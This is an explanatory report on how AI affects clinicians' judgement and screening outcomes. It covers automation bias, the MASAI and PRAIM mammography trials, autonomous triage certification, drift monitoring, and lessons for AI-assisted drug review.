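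In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainees in Romania graded mammograms alone, then saw their own grades and the AI's output four weeks later. They changed only 9.7% of their grades, but the share of suspicious breasts that they graded as suspicious rose from 72% to 82%, using two experts' judgement as the standard. No group took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

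In Everett's trial, however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did at least as well as those who judged first. They also scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This isn't surprising when the model is usually right, because doctors who see its answer first usually start from a good one. Having doctors judge first may lower average accuracy in exchange for a better chance of catching the occasional bad answer. It also keeps experts in practice at working without AI.

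The expert's answer can also influence the model's. Everett and colleagues compared the model's diagnoses with the doctor's first three in a sample of cases. The model's list included all three in 48% of cases when the model had received the doctor's answer, and in 3% when it had not. If the model is meant to provide a second opinion, the software should store the model's answer before giving it the expert's.

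#### AI as a separate reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, AI and radiologists read the images independently, and disagreements went to discussion. This protects the first readings from automation bias, but the people who settle disagreements can still neglect the AI's flags. A hospital could hide from them whether a flag came from a radiologist or from software, which would require both to mark the image in the same way. This could also leave out the radiologist's reasons for a flag, which can be useful evidence, so the hospital should test whether hiding the source improves decisions.

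### Confidence scores and explanations

After the 2023 experiment, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, according to RSNA. Pesapane warns that a score of 87 doesn't mean an 87% chance of cancer. A hospital that displays scores should therefore tell radiologists how often women with each score turned out to have cancer.

A randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a similar idea with language models. Seventy-two doctors worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three pieces of advice contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how three other models rated the advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

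This is promising, although the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than mistakes those models would make themselves. If all the models misread the same table, the light would be green, and the expert might check less carefully than with no light.

Explanations have had mixed results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms:

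| Form of advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors. The model was also right more often when its output included reasoning (80% of cases compared with 75%). The advantage of showing reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant in cases where all three forms of advice (a single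 diagnosis, a ranked list and a diagnosis with reasoning) were right or all three were wrong. The evidence against ranked lists is stronger, because radiologists usually accepted the top diagnosis even when it was wrong.

Findings also conflict on heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, six radiologists followed wrong advice 36.1% of the time without heatmaps and about 17% with them. Rezazade Mehrizi's study of 92 radiologists found little benefit from heatmaps or from data about each case.

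The way the Milan study created its errors may explain part of the difference. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, a heatmap could have contradicted the altered grade and revealed the error. When a model itself makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may make the mistake more convincing.

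General warnings are easy to give but unreliable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI in a made-up task of sorting tissue samples. But when Rezazade Mehrizi's team showed radiologists a video about AI's pitfalls before the test, it made little difference.

### Planted errors, workload limits and source checks

None of the experiments above tested these three measures in daily work, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning.

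**Planted errors.** A manager can plant known errors in some of the material that experts check and count how many they catch. The experts then see errors more often, and the manager can estimate the catch rate used in the arithmetic above. Suppose drug reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%, and also find 20 real ones. If real errors are equally hard to spot, there were probably about 25, and about five were missed. Because 50 planted errors is a small sample, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 90%.

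The planted errors should include omissions as well as false statements. The software also has to remove every planted error before anyone signs the document. A hospital can similarly add old scans with known cancers to the reading list, as long as nobody can send out a report on them.

**Workload limits.** Managers can cut checking time without changing any official procedure, by assigning more drafts. If a reviewer has 30 hours a week to check drafts with 400 statements each, nine drafts allow 30 seconds per statement and fifteen allow 18. In Al-Bazzaz's study, radiologists took 13 seconds per mammogram with AI and 21 without it. They also found fewer cancers with AI, though the study doesn't show that speed caused the misses. When checking times fall, managers should look at the catch rate before counting the faster checking as a gain.

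**Source checks.** *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) advises ultrasound staff to treat every automatic measurement as preliminary, confirm that the software measured between the right points on the image, and measure again by hand if in doubt. In a drug review, the equivalent is to open the table behind each important number. The reviewer can read the number in the table first and then compare it with the model's, to avoid being influenced by the draft. This should catch invented studies and miscopied numbers, but not omissions.

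### Checking a drug review

None of these experiments involved drug reviewers, so applying their results to drug review is an inference. Reviewers work for months on one application and have colleagues from other disciplines, which may make them harder to mislead than a doctor reading a short written case. But their material is much harder to check than a mark on a mammogram.

The clearest difference is that a reviewer who reads only a summary can't see what it left out, while Taib's readers could still see the whole mammogram when the software missed a cancer. If a set of summaries contains ten errors and four are omissions, a reviewer who catches 80% of the other six will find about five of the ten.

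For high-risk tasks, the reviewer should start with the data. Before opening an AI summary of a drug's safety, the reviewer or a statistician could use ordinary code to list and count the deaths, serious adverse events and patients who left the trial. The reviewer would also write down the main safety concerns, then open the summary and look for differences. This takes up much of the time the summary was meant to save, so it makes little sense for low-risk tasks such as writing meeting notes or searching for old guidance.

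Another arrangement uses the model as a second reader. The reviewer writes the safety section, and the model lists safety concerns from the application without seeing the reviewer's draft. A colleague then examines every concern that appears in only one of the two documents. This reveals omissions unless both documents leave out the same fact. The Swedish results suggest that colleagues may dismiss the model's concerns too readily, so they should record a reason for each one they reject.

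Team leaders and division directors, who also read the review, would protect better against errors by recalculating a few important results from the patient data than by reading the whole draft again.

To find out whether these checks work, a regulator needs a record of how people change their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting both the changes that corrected a mistake and those that introduced one. In Everett's trial, among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw it.

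The FDA could run a similar experiment on applications it has already decided. It could remove a few known safety signals from the AI summaries, randomly assign reviewers to start from either a summary or the data, and count how many of those signals each group finds.

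## Trying AI in live screening and deciding which scans it may report alone

Tests on stored scans measure a model's accuracy, and experiments show how readers respond to it, but only a trial in ordinary care can show whether patients do better when the model is used. Breast screening has one completed randomised trial and several large studies with weaker designs. Radiologists read every mammogram in that trial, so it doesn't show whether software can safely report some mammograms alone.

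### Why a trial has to include the staff and the queue

With stored scans, researchers often can't tell whether the software is right to flag a woman whom radiologists cleared, because nobody recalled her for further tests at the time. They also can't tell from stored scans how radiologists will read once they see the software's output, or whether a faster report will change what happens to the patient.

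*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five English NHS trusts that analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by GPs. On randomly chosen days, the AI software moved X-rays it flagged as abnormal to the front of the reporting queue. Staff could see its findings on all days, so the trial tested only the reordering.

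| Median time from X-ray to | Usual queue | AI-ordered queue |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, but the result was the same when the researchers counted only scans done within 14 days. Among those scans, the median wait was eight days in both groups.

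Most of the delay occurred at other stages. English guidance recommends a CT scan on the same day as a suspicious X-ray, but only 172 of the 13,347 patients who had a CT scan got it that day. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers read each X-ray immediately and could send the patient straight for a CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't use AI to reorder X-rays in this setting unless they also change the steps that follow.

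A drug regulator could be disappointed in the same way. A language model that cuts a search from days to minutes won't lead to an earlier decision if the application is waiting for a factory inspection.

### How MASAI worked

Researchers in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the AI-supported group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Two radiologists also read any mammogram the software failed to process.

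Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to turn on the software's marks only after reading the images themselves. The researchers showed the score because they wanted radiologists to be less inclined to recall women with low scores and more inclined to recall those with high ones. The experiments in the previous section treated this kind of influence as a danger.

The radiologists used their own judgment rather than simply following the software. The researchers told them to recall every woman whose score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women.

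Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years and reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
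| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. The 83 extra recalls led to the detection of 76 more cancers and only seven more false alarms, an unusually good ratio for a screening test.

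#### What the additional cancers were

Whether those 76 women benefited depends on what kind of cancer they had. Fifty-three had invasive cancers, which had grown into surrounding tissue. The other 23 had in situ cancers, which had not spread beyond where they began. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous, so finding more of them can add to overdiagnosis.

The AI group had no increase in the lowest grade of the main in situ type, and about half of its additional in situ cancers were high-grade. It also had more small invasive tumours, including 16 of the aggressive triple-negative type, compared with 6 in the other group. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grows most slowly. The mix suggests that AI-supported reading found some dangerous cancers early and perhaps some that would never have caused harm.

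### How to read the interval-cancer result

MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported reading avoided an increase in interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), or 12% fewer with AI.

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Before the trial, the researchers decided that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which is a ratio of 1.20. The upper end of the interval is 1.18, so AI-supported reading passed. This is called a non-inferiority result, which means the new method isn't worse by more than a chosen margin. With the same ratio of 0.88 but fewer women, the interval would have been wider and the method could have failed.

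At the trial's rate, two readers would leave 176 interval cancers in a programme of 100,000 women. With AI-supported reading, the result is compatible with anything from 114 to 208, and the researchers' limit was 211. Whether 44% less reading would justify up to 35 additional interval cancers is a judgement that can't be made from the statistics.

The confidence interval also includes 1, so MASAI did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. Some reports overstate the result. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI-supported mammography reduces later diagnoses by 12%, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, refers to "significant decreases". An expert panel's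 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it came from detecting more cancers at screening rather than from fewer cancers appearing later. Only interval cancers count as misses here, so extra detections raise sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

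Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers at the start. Yet after two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest must be cancers that AI-supported reading found earlier than usual, or cancers that would otherwise never have been diagnosed. If the AI group has fewer cancers at later screens, early detection is the likelier explanation.

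Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, lists other limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The trial took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced readers, and it recorded no data on ethnicity. Sweden also recalls few women, so a programme that recalls twice as many may get a different balance of detected cancers and false alarms. In January 2026, MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography with published results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

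### PRAIM in Germany

PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), was more than four times as large as MASAI and took place in more varied conditions. It included 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists used mammography machines from five manufacturers. Two radiologists still read each mammogram.

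Vara's software helped radiologists by tagging 57% of mammograms as normal in their worklist and by providing a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these suspicious scans normal, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 women turned out to have cancers that would otherwise have been missed at that screen.

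Readers found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about the same.

#### What the missing randomisation leaves uncertain

Each woman's group depended on whether radiologists chose to open her mammogram in Vara's viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before deciding. Some read the mammograms tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. That left the comparison group with more of the suspicious mammograms. Eisemann's team calls this "severe selection bias" and had to change its analysis plan.

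The new analysis gave most weight to mammograms that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without AI. It took account of who the readers were and whether the software had tagged the mammogram as normal. This made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
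| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Without the adjustment, AI appears to find about 8% more cancers and cause 16% more recalls. The direction of the adjustment makes sense, because the AI group had more of the easy mammograms. The researchers also ran a check in which AI should have had no effect, and found an effect of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −10% to +12%, so a moderate bias could remain. For example, among mammograms without a "normal" tag, radiologists may have moved the most worrying ones to the other viewer, and the adjustment didn't account for how worrying each one was.

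PRAIM also raises more concern about overdiagnosis than MASAI does. The adjusted rate of in situ cancer rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. The 2025 results don't include interval cancers because the researchers needed another two to three years of follow-up to count them.

PRAIM is good evidence that AI can work across many sites without an obvious rise in recalls. MASAI is the better guide to how much AI improves detection, because it assigned women to its two groups at random. It also matters that Vara paid for PRAIM, as MedTech Dive reports, and that the company's co-founder Stefan Bunk co-wrote the study. Public bodies and cancer charities funded MASAI.

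### Other arrangements in live screening

AI's effect varies with its role. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. The gain was much smaller than MASAI's, but the two studies used different software as well as different ways of working, so the comparison doesn't show which arrangement is best.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports tests of Google's mammography system in the NHS. On 115,973 stored mammograms, the AI had a sensitivity of 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. Both figures are low partly because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. They then ran the system on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live cases differed enough from the stored ones that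 the researchers had to reset the system's threshold. If software reports scans alone, its threshold also determines how many women get no human reader.

### Systems that report without a specialist

IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 to look for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. It works in primary care, and no clinician interprets the images. It is a weak precedent for breast screening because it brings a test to clinics that usually have no eye specialist, whereas autonomous triage in Europe would remove two specialists who already read the scan.

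In 2022 Oxipit received a CE mark for ChestLink, an AI tool that reports on chest X-rays by itself when it classifies them as completely healthy and passes all others to a radiologist, according to Slashdot's *EU Clears First Autonomous X-Ray-Analyzing AI*.

LungIMPACT gives some idea of the risk, although it used different software that was not designed to work alone. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people, and the software had found nothing abnormal on the X-rays of 55 of them. Radiologists or reporting radiographers had noted some abnormality in 22 of the 55. If the software had reported the X-rays it found normal alone, without a human reader, those 22 people would have lost a chance of earlier investigation. But the software also flagged something in 53 people whose human report was normal, and their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 when both the software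 and the human reader reported an abnormality. Human readers and the software each flagged patients that the other missed, which favours using both where staff are available.

### Vara's certificate for mammograms

In September 2026, Vara announced the first CE certificate for autonomous triage in breast screening. The certificate puts the product in Class IIb, a medium- to high-risk category. It covers organised screening of women without symptoms, so a hospital can't use the product for autonomous triage of a woman who has found a lump. At least one radiologist must read every mammogram that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal. Each site also runs Vara's monitoring system, which returns the site to full human reading if performance moves outside set limits.

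#### The evidence behind it

Vara describes PRAIM as an important part of the evidence. The Next Web raises the strongest objection, which is that PRAIM tested AI-supported reading by two radiologists, not autonomous triage. The outlet adds that Vara hasn't named the notified body that assessed the product. The PRAIM paper does include the company's figure of 461,818 women, which The Next Web wrongly says is missing. It is the number left after exclusions from the 463,094 women screened.

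Eisemann's team used data from PRAIM to calculate what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Radiologists' reading workload would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Only 45 of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists found in the study (1.6%) were in mammograms tagged as normal.

That calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found, so it omits any that both they and the software missed. The "normal" tag may also have made radiologists less careful. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged mammograms when at least one reader used Vara's viewer, and 2.3 when neither did. If the tag did make them less careful, the 1.6% is too low. But the two rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists chose their own cases, so chance or selection could explain the difference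 between them.

MASAI doesn't fill the gap, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. The study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", Gommers says in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

A Spanish trial comes closer to a direct test. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) compared standard reading by two radiologists with a strategy that excluded low-risk examinations from human reading, applying both to the same 31,301 women. The second strategy could remove nearly two-thirds of examinations from radiologists' workload, according to Bahl (2026) in *Breast Imaging in Focus*. This paired design is safer for the women because radiologists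 still read every examination under the standard strategy. It also lets researchers identify each cancer that the radiologists found but the software would have cleared.

#### Who is using it

In its announcement, Vara names no programme that has adopted autonomous triage. The company offers it across Europe, but programmes may use it only where national guidelines allow. In Germany, Vara's home market, two doctors must independently read each mammogram, according to DocCheck's *Was ist besser als zwei Ärzte*. England has a similar rule.

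Vara says more than half of Germany's screening programme runs on its software, but this refers to its products in general. The company's figures for its share vary from about 50% to more than 60%.

Some experts want the rules to change. Alexander Katalinic, who worked on PRAIM, argues in AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe* that programmes using AI can justifiably stop having two people read each scan. One radiologist could still read every scan, as one did for most women in MASAI. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the Italian Mammography Screening Group and nine other scientific societies have proposed a recommendation that goes beyond the current European ones.

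AI-supported reading has spread much faster. Many Swedish regions have started to introduce it, according to Lund University. The MASAI evidence applies to these programmes as long as a radiologist reads each mammogram.

If a programme adopts autonomous triage, it should tell women beforehand that a person might not look at their scan. A policy brief by Global Health Hub Germany (2026) warns that complying with the EU AI Act doesn't by itself ensure that patients get a clear explanation of AI's part in their care.

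### Twelve cancers in unread scans

In an invented example, a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have a cancer that will be found either at this screen or before the next one. The software reports half of the mammograms alone, and these include 2% of the cancers. Radiologists have 50,000 fewer mammograms to read, but none of them will see those 12 cancers, about one for every 4,200 women the software clears.

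The 2% is realistic. In PRAIM's comparison group, where neither radiologist used Vara's viewer, 2.1% of the cancers found were in mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study of stored Norwegian scans in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

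Human readers miss cancers too. At the 73.8% sensitivity of MASAI's two-reader group, they would find 443 of the 600 and miss 157. German screening found a similar share of cancers between 2011 and 2016, about 70% to 72%, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Most of the missed cancers would not have been visible at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 31%. At that rate, about 49 of the 157 missed cancers would have been visible, four times as many as the 12.

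Radiologists would have missed some of these 12 cancers even if they had read the scans. If they had found the usual three-quarters, leaving the scans unread would add nine missed cancers. The true number may be lower, because cancers on scans that the software rates as clearly normal are probably also hard for a person to see.

The programme can compare that loss with the time it saves. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each mammogram tagged as normal. At that speed, one radiologist would need about 540 hours to read the 50,000 mammograms.

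| Share of the 12 that a radiologist would have found | Cancers lost by not reading | Reading time saved per cancer lost |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 45 hours |
| Three-quarters | 9 | 60 hours |
| Half | 6 | 90 hours |
| A quarter | 3 | 180 hours |

PRAIM's readers took an average of 67 seconds on each of the other mammograms. At that rate, one radiologist would need about 930 hours to read the remaining 50,000 and would find more than 400 cancers, or about one every two hours. The best argument for autonomous triage is that radiologists find very little in an hour spent on mammograms the software considers clearly normal, and might help more patients by spending that hour elsewhere.

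But 540 hours is only about a third of a full-time job. Most of the possible saving comes from replacing two readers with one, which the MASAI randomised trial tested. With two readers, the programme needs 200,000 readings. A MASAI-style arrangement would cut that to about 112,000, and leaving half the mammograms unread would save another 50,000, mostly quick ones. A programme with two readers can therefore start with the MASAI-style arrangement, which saves more and is better tested.

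AI-supported reading would find enough additional cancers to make up for the 12. At MASAI's AI-supported sensitivity of 80.5%, radiologists would find 483 of the 600 cancers. Even if they lost all 12, they would still find 28 more than two readers without AI. But a programme that used AI and still had a person read every mammogram would get the same gains without losing the 12.

### How large a trial would need to be

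A trial like MASAI would be too small to detect a loss of this size. Adding nine interval cancers to 157 is an increase of about 6%, and MASAI's margin allowed any increase below 20%. To rule out a 6% increase with the same method, researchers would need roughly ten times as many women, or about a million.

A paired trial needs far fewer women, because researchers can count the relevant cancers directly, but even 31,301 might not be enough. If radiologists found 6 cancers per 1,000 women, they would find about 190 in total, and 2% of these is only about four. With four cancers in the cleared group, the true share could plausibly be from under 1% to about 5%, or from about 3 to more than 30 unseen cancers in the example programme.

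Several national programmes could run the same version of the software in the background while radiologists continue to read every mammogram, then pool their results. They would have to hide the software's "normal" tag from the radiologists so that it couldn't influence the readings used to judge the software. They would also need to agree in advance on how many missed cancers to accept per 100,000 women.

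## Watching performance after the model goes into use

A model that passes its tests can still get worse once people rely on it. Drift is a change in a model's performance after deployment, often because something around the model has changed. Brady and colleagues tell hospitals to expect a model's accuracy to fall over time even if the model itself never changes. Hospitals and regulators therefore need a way to notice the decline and a way to work without the model while someone looks for the cause.

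### What causes drift

An image model computes its scores from pixel values, which depend on the machine that took the image. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* reports that mammography machines reduce noise, sharpen edges and adjust contrast to suit the human eye, and that AI companies design their products for these processed images. If a new scanner or a software upgrade changes the processing, radiologists may hardly notice, but the model's scores can shift. Because the threshold stays the same, the model then flags more or fewer women.

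At a Scottish screening service, an upgrade to the mammography machines' software roughly tripled the share of women that one AI product would have recalled, while the human first readers' rate hardly changed. The AI itself had stayed the same, although Brady and colleagues attribute the increase to an AI update.

Google's mammography system had a similar problem in the live NHS test covered in the previous section. Researchers had set its threshold using scans from around 2016, but the test took place at two London services in the winter of 2023–24. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives the share of women that the AI and the first human reader would each have recalled:

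| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Human reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Human reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to exceed the human reader's by no more than 2 percentage points. After about two weeks, they saw that the gap was far larger and reset the AI's threshold, which solved the problem at service 1 but not at service 2. Newer scanners were probably one cause. On the older, stored scans, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. The human readers had also become more selective, and the mix of women had changed.

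Setting a separate threshold for each type of machine can help. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, which covered three devices, separate thresholds cut the number of mammograms the AI flagged by nearly a third.

The patients can also change. Several European breast screening programmes are inviting new age groups, so a model may be used on women unlike those it was tested on. The meaning of a sign can change as well. Swollen lymph nodes in the armpit are a possible sign of cancer, for example, but COVID-19 vaccination gave them a common, harmless cause.

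In drug review, the tool itself is more likely to change. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the underlying model, prompts, search method and safeguards among the parts of a generative medical device that can change. These parts can also change in a regulator's tool.

When the FDA moved Elsa from Claude to Gemini, staff knew they needed to retest it. Gradual changes are harder to notice. Sponsors may start sending longer files or a new kind of table, or a colleague may edit a shared prompt. Reviewers who come to trust the tool may also ask it harder questions, which will raise its error rate even though the software hasn't changed.

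### A monitoring plan

A hospital or regulator can watch four kinds of signal, some of which appear much sooner than others:

| Signal | In breast screening | In drug review | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Scanner models, image-processing versions, women's ages, scans the AI never processed | Document types and lengths, unreadable files | Same day |
| Outputs | Share of scans flagged, spread of scores | Length of summaries, share of "not found" answers | Days or weeks |
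| Disagreement | Flags that radiologists reject, cancers they find without a flag | Corrections that reviewers make to drafts | Weeks or months |
| Late outcomes | Interval cancers | Safety problems found after approval | Years |

To use these signals, staff must record what is normal when they accept the model. For a language model, they must also record the prompt and model version.

Counting the scans that the AI didn't process takes little effort and can reveal a large failure. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study in Aberdeen, an old coding error ended staff's computer sessions after 30 minutes without activity. As a result, images from 4,992 women, or 29%, never reached the AI. The AI's accuracy figures couldn't have revealed this, because they covered only the scans it had read.

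Disagreement between the model and radiologists is harder to interpret. Brady and colleagues suggest using software to compare the model's results with radiologists' final reports, but they warn that this doesn't suit measurements people can't easily repeat or predictions of future disease. The radiologist may also be wrong. If automation bias leads radiologists to accept more of the model's mistakes, disagreement will fall while accuracy gets worse. A sudden fall in disagreement therefore deserves as much attention as a rise.

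#### Limits and the way back

A monitoring programme has to set how far a signal can move before staff act. If it checks 20 signals a week and investigates any that falls outside its usual 95% range, it should expect about one false alarm a week, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously. With limits of three standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual size of chance variation), it would expect about three false alarms a year but would miss smaller changes. A sensible compromise is to investigate a signal when it passes the narrower limit and stop using the model when it passes the wider one. A new scanner or model version should trigger a retest even if every signal is within its limits.

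Brady and colleagues want institutions to write down whom to notify and how staff will work during an investigation. Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a nonprofit that tests medical devices, urges buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). That person should be able to act without waiting for a committee.

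Hospitals and regulators also have to be able to return to the old procedure. A radiology programme needs enough readers to work without AI, and a drug regulator needs search tools that work without the language model. A regulator can't count on returning to the previous model, because the supplier may have retired it or the government may have ordered agencies to stop using it, as happened with Claude.

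### How Vara's ATMON works

ATMON, short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring, is the safety system behind Vara's certified product for autonomous triage. All the public details come from Vara, which says ATMON sets and monitors the threshold at each site and tracks changes in mammography hardware, system health and daily performance signals. It also tracks cancer detection and recall rates. If the signals move outside defined limits, it returns the site to full radiologist reading.

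Vara says it has monitored every clinical case since 2019, and it now offers ATMON to customers who use its AI in other ways. The company's announcements don't give the limits, the number of times a site has gone back to full reading, or the results of any test that introduced faults deliberately.

From this description, ATMON should be good at catching sudden technical problems. If a site installed a new machine and the share of mammograms that the AI cleared jumped from 50% to 65%, the change would be obvious within days.

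A loss of sensitivity to cancer is much harder to detect. In the previous section's example, the software cleared 50,000 of 100,000 mammograms, including 12 from women with cancer. If drift doubled the missed cancers to 24, the software would clear 50,012 mammograms, and daily counts wouldn't show the difference. Having radiologists read a random 5% of the cleared mammograms wouldn't help much, since those 2,500 scans would contain about one cancer. The programme would have to wait for interval cancers to appear, so automatic monitoring can't replace follow-up of the women screened.

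Returning to full reading also takes staff. At the 39 seconds that PRAIM's radiologists spent on each mammogram tagged as normal, two people each reading all 50,000 would need about 21 hours a week between them. A programme that had cut those hours would not have the staff to resume full reading.

The programme must also decide what to do about women the software cleared before a fault was found. If a fault lasted three weeks before ATMON caught it, the software would have cleared about 2,900 mammograms in that time. One radiologist could read them in about 31 hours, and that seems well worth doing. Vara's announcements don't mention doing this.

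### How a fall in sensitivity can go unnoticed

Suppose a programme screens 20,000 women a year, of whom 120 have a cancer that will be found either at the screen or before the next one. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, screening finds 84 of them instead of 96.

The number of cancers found varies from year to year even when nothing is wrong. For rare events like these, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected number, or about 10 when 96 are expected. A fall of 12 is only slightly larger than one standard deviation. If the programme investigated whenever its total was two standard deviations below normal, at 76 or fewer, it would notice the problem in only about one year in five. Adding up the totals over several years helps, but it would take about five years to have an 80% chance of noticing. By then the programme would have missed 60 additional cancers.

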